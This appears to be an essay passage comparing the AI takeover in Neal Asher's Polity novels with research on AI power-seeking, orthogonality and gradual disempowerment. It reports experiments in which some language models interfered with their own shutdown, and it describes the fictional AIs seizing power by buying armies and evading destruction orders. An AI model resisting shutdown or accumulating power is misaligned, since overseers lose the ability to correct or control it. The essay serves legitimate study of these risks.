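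An unelected superintelligence is still an odd ruler for a libertarian's utopia. In the 2017 interview on The Skinner, Asher said that the AIs lack the drives of human politicians, whose scramble for power and money is "just an evolutionary imperative". If evolved drives make governments meddle, a government without them might be very strong and still leave people alone, as the Polity mostly does in their private lives. But the AIs of the Quiet War also pursued money and power, and did so more successfully than any politician.

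Asher's Owner trilogy depicts the opposite case, in which humans keep control and use it terribly. An authoritarian state governs an overcrowded Earth that is running out of resources. In the last volume, *Jupiter War*, the dictator Serene Galahad has killed half the population with a virus triggered by implants in people's brains, according to Kirkus Reviews. Asher told Barnes & Noble that such means of control in the hands of an authoritarian government felt "closer to home" than the other horrors he has written.

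Polity citizens carry hardware in their heads too, and in *War Bodies* the AIs stand by while a young commander gains complete control over his soldiers' loyalty. Asher seems to worry less about the technology than about who controls it. Galahad's enemy, Alan Saul, is a fusion of human and artificial intelligence whose mind has spread through a space station's systems. Even in a trilogy about human tyranny, the main opposition is one enormously powerful mind that nobody elected, although Asher calls Saul "in some respects an anti-hero".

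## What does the story show about a real AI takeover?

Few people have used the Quiet War to think about real AI, and most of them gave it a sentence or two. The February 2026 essay *Quiet War* uses it the most. It finds Asher's takeover much more realistic than *The Terminator*, in which a military AI called Skynet decides "in microseconds" to exterminate humanity. The essay also warns that "our quiet war has already begun", because finance, hiring, media and government already leave many decisions to automated systems and nobody has specifically agreed to the overall result.

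The comparison depends on calling the takeover "mostly voluntary", but Asher called it a "usurpation", which means taking power without a right to it. A company that buys software to sort job applications does so willingly, and the software doesn't hire mercenaries as Asher's AIs did. The essay's scenario is worth worrying about, but it resembles the shortened quotation more than the novel. The essay says that the Polity's AIs have their own agendas and that present-day systems have none. It warns of an "algorithmic dictatorship with no dictator to blame or overthrow", whereas the Polity has a dictator, which Cormac kills.

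Other readers cite the Polity as a hopeful example. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (Boris the Brave, 2025) mentions people who want more fiction about positive AI superintelligence, then argues that Banks's Culture is a poor model. In the 2025 Hacker News discussion of that piece, the commenter ableal answered the request by suggesting Asher, who "did pretty well with his Polity universe". The comment also praises the crab-like aliens and the weird biology, and nobody pursued the suggestion. WIRED's *The Polity is libertarian space opera done right* (2018), reposted on the blog GD's Political Animal, had already described the Polity as a benevolent civilisation, but it was recommending the books to readers of adventure stories.

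Scholars have focused on other aspects of Asher's work. Slocombe (2019), in *Post-national futures in national contexts*, discusses AI in works by Asher, Banks and Alastair Reynolds, but focuses mainly on their relation to Britain and its regions. SF Encyclopedia's entry on Asher mentions rule by AIs but not the Quiet War. One long online survey of AI takeovers in popular culture runs from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) to the 2025 film *The Electric State* without mentioning the Polity. This is too little evidence to say that the story has shaped how people think about AI risk, though it could still be a good model of a real takeover that few people have noticed.

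### Ambition and kindness

Asher said in 2017 that AI rule turns out well because the AIs lack the drives that evolution gave human politicians. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel makes a similar argument about real machines in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He argues that self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and that computers don't mind being switched off. Shermer (2017), a science writer and professional sceptic, argues that AI doomsday scenarios often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called his case "a jumble of misconstrued ideas", but this part of it has some force, because engineers don't have to build machines that feel envy or fear old age.

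But evolution also gave people the traits that make some of them decent rulers. Parents love their children, and most people feel some pity for strangers, probably because these feelings helped their ancestors survive and raise families. If a machine has no ambition because it never evolved, the same reasoning implies that it has no compassion either. Asher's explanation might account for AIs that leave people alone, but it can't account for the AI that stayed behind on Klurhammon to help the inhabitants.

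Asher's AIs therefore need some reason to care about people, and he is vague about where they got one. He told SFFWorld about a scene he half remembered from the Cormac books, in which someone reminds a robot that it isn't supposed to harm humans and the robot replies, "Whatever gave you that strange idea?" The line mocks Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, so Asher has evidently ruled out a built-in commandment. The governments and corporations that first employed the AIs wanted gain, which makes them an unlikely source of concern for people. In Gizmodo's *Science fiction authors decide*, a round-up from about 2013, the novelist Karl Schroeder calls a self-interested AI a "completely avoidable design failure", because designers would have to invent artificial desire as well as artificial intelligence. He may be right, but then the outcome depends on designers getting the desires right,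 and Asher's history doesn't include any who did.

Real AI systems complicate the argument further because, although they didn't evolve, they learn from enormous amounts of writing by humans, who did. They could pick up a version of human ambition from it, along with a version of human kindness.

An AI could also seek power without craving it. The novelist Peter Watts once doubted that Skynet would defend itself, since it has no limbic system and so wouldn't fear for its life. In the comments on his post *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…*, a reader agreed but asked him about *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro imagines a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would then win no more games. It has a reason to acquire more computing power, even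 if that power belongs to someone else, because it would play better. It also has a reason to protect its goal, because with a different one it would stop trying to win. These reasons all follow from its preference for winning at chess, without any fear or greed. Omohundro expects such tendencies in advanced systems unless designers counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up this argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and joined it to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, one of Bostrom's examples. Greater intelligence would make an AI with that goal better at counting, but not necessarily make it want anything else. The thesis allows for kind superintelligences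 but leaves open how common they would be. It does imply that being "better at running everything" doesn't show that AIs can be trusted to have good goals. Asher's Erebus, a brilliant strategist with appalling aims, fits the thesis.

Omohundro's argument fits the Quiet War better than Asher's own explanation does. Even if the AIs wanted only to stop human wars, they would have needed money, soldiers and control of communications, and they would have had to survive their owners' orders to destroy them. They could have gathered all this without greed, but AIs with dreadful aims would have gathered the same things. Until the takeover was complete, a human could not have told from this conduct whether the AIs' aims were good or dreadful.

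Experiments on trained models are relevant to part of this. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave thirteen AI models simple tasks and let them discover that they would be shut down before finishing. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism so that they could continue, even when explicitly told not to. The rate of interference reached 97 per cent under some versions of the instructions, but changes in wording altered the results considerably, and some models hardly ever interfered.

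These models had no limbic system, and only a few easy problems were at stake. So even if computers don't mind being switched off, as Pagel assures us, they may not allow it. The experiment doesn't show that the models wanted to survive, let alone rule. They may have given the task more weight than the shutdown instruction, which would be a small example of Omohundro's point, or they may have misunderstood what the researchers wanted.

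An AI can also have a reason to seek power without having a good enough reason to attempt a takeover. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AIs could take over very easily, by many routes. A weaker AI has to consider what happens if it fails, and what it could get by cooperating. Asher's AIs could already take over easily by the time national leaders noticed them. Moderately capable AIs might never reach that position, or might be content with much less power.

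### The Quiet War and gradual disempowerment

Much of what happens in the Quiet War could happen without AIs scheming to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of society through incremental improvements in AI, with no abrupt takeover. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests because people vote and choose what to buy, and because institutions depend on people to do the work and the thinking. If AI does the work and the thinking instead, both sources of influence weaken, and losing influence in one part of society worsens the losses in others.

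The process begins when firms and governments use AI because it does some job more cheaply or competently, and those that refuse fall behind. Asher's rival polities likewise employ AI "for gain", each presumably afraid of the others. One Hacker News commenter argued similarly that a civilisation without the Culture's superintelligent Minds probably couldn't compete with civilisations that had them. In Asher's universe, the Prador suffer for lacking comparable AI.

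*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. Asher assumes this too. His AIs start companies and buy armies in an economy that keeps working well, and no government stops the technology in time.

People then hand over one task after another to AIs. Each handover is sensible by itself, but eventually AIs stand between a decision and its execution. That is how launch orders could fail to arrive in *Brass Man*. Asher also includes the corporations with human mercenaries, which seem less odd in light of *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models. It predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous AIs, and that important work could drift away from human values if those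 teams win. Asher's mercenaries are an extreme example of such a team, with the AI as the employer.

The most important part of Kulveit and colleagues' account is that people lose their leverage over governments. A government that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, because they can strike, refuse to pay or refuse to shoot. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and many treat them worse. AI labour could put every government in that position. The Polity is already in it, since its factory stations build warships that need no crew and a general strike would hardly affect Earth Central. During the Quiet War, however, the AIs still had to hire people to fight for them. This gave humans some leverage, which the mercenaries gave up for money.

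Another question is whether people in the Polity could regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an outcome in which humans stay "numerous and materially prosperous" but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. The Polity could fit this description, which requires that people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The paper scores effective human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence), but doesn't specify how that influence is divided among people. This makes the Polity hard to score, because some people have much more influence than others. The farmers of Klurhammon couldn't keep out a runcible, whereas Cormac can kill the head of state, though he can only replace it with another AI.

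*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Kulveit and colleagues' description of people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This description fits the Polity's politics better than its private life. Citizens can't choose who governs them, but they have enough resources to buy a new body or a ticket to another star.

The comparison between the Quiet War and gradual disempowerment fails more seriously over intention. In Asher's summary the AIs "decide enough is enough" and carry out a coup. Gradual disempowerment requires no such decision, and 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* stresses that it could happen even if developers kept AIs from seeking power. Every system might do what its owner asked while competition between the owners pushed people aside. A test that reliably caught scheming AIs would have stopped the Quiet War, but it wouldn't stop gradual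 disempowerment. The Quiet War therefore combines a long period of growing dependence with a later, deliberate seizure of power by AIs that had prepared for it, two scenarios that researchers usually treat separately.

The other failure concerns what happens after the takeover. Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will have less reason to look after people once they no longer need them, but Asher's AIs go on looking after most people for centuries after they stop needing them. A ruler without serious competitors can support people who contribute nothing, whereas firms in a fiercely competitive market can't, so a single AI government might be safer in this respect than many obedient AIs with rival owners. But that government would still need a reason to support them. Asher simply gives the AIs a good disposition, and nothing in the way they took power would have produced one.

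Some people would accept disempowerment on these terms. A reader commenting in 2026 on the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, didn't see the Culture as a disastrous outcome and thought disempowerment was effectively inevitable. Another, on Hacker News, pointed out that most of us already have little power to shape our civilisation. That's true of individuals, but large numbers of them can still vote out a government together, which people in the Polity can't do.

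A society that limits AIs to particular tasks, such as driving cars, may still find it hard to keep them from governing if one of those tasks is important enough. Klurhammon's AI arrived to operate a runcible and in effect became the planet's governor.

### Good stories and likely ones

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom warned of "good-story bias". People get much of their idea of the future from novels and films, whose writers choose scenarios that make good plots. Audiences are therefore likely to overestimate the chances of exciting futures and underestimate those of dull or abrupt ones. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning and nothing replaces it.

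The bias probably affects humanity's survival in Asher's story more than the quietness of the takeover. Company accounts and undelivered messages make a poor plot, and Asher covers the takeover in a paragraph, so he probably didn't make it quiet to excite readers. But a series about human secret agents needs humans, so any takeover in its past must have left plenty of them alive and given them something to do. Earth Central's reliance on an armed human agent is suspect for the same reason, since a superintelligence with warships and androids would probably have little use for him. The survival of humans in the Polity is therefore not evidence about how a real takeover would end.

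Detail also misleads readers, because a story becomes easier to believe as its author fills in the steps, even though each added step is one more thing that has to happen. As a hypothetical example, if a benign takeover required AIs to become rich, gain control of the weapons, act together and then remain kind, and each step had a 70 per cent chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 24 per cent. Asher's paragraph in *Brass Man* feels more convincing than a bare statement that AIs might take over peacefully, but it must be less probable, because it describes only one of many ways that could happen.

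In the interview on The Skinner, Asher says that the questions in his fiction are real, including how people will deal with AI, but that he is "no prophet" and his first aim is to entertain. Fiction can still test whether a scenario is coherent. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) describes, and departs from, a common view among scholars that science fiction lets the public reason about such scenarios. That reasoning can weaken unfounded fears and lead people to consider fears that sound far-fetched. This test is weak because a novelist can skip a step that doesn't work, and Asher doesn't show how the AIs acquire their good intentions. But a story that shows one coherent route to a scenario is enough to answer someone who says that no route exists.

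Shermer quotes an objection from Eric Schmidt, then at Google, who asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI takeover and turn the computers off. In *Brass Man* the leaders notice and give the order, but too late for anyone to carry it out. Asher himself raised another objection in the Gizmodo round-up, saying that vast intelligence won't do much good "if you can't even pick up a screwdriver". He had answered this some eight years earlier in *Brass Man*, where the AIs get rich and pay humans to do the work.
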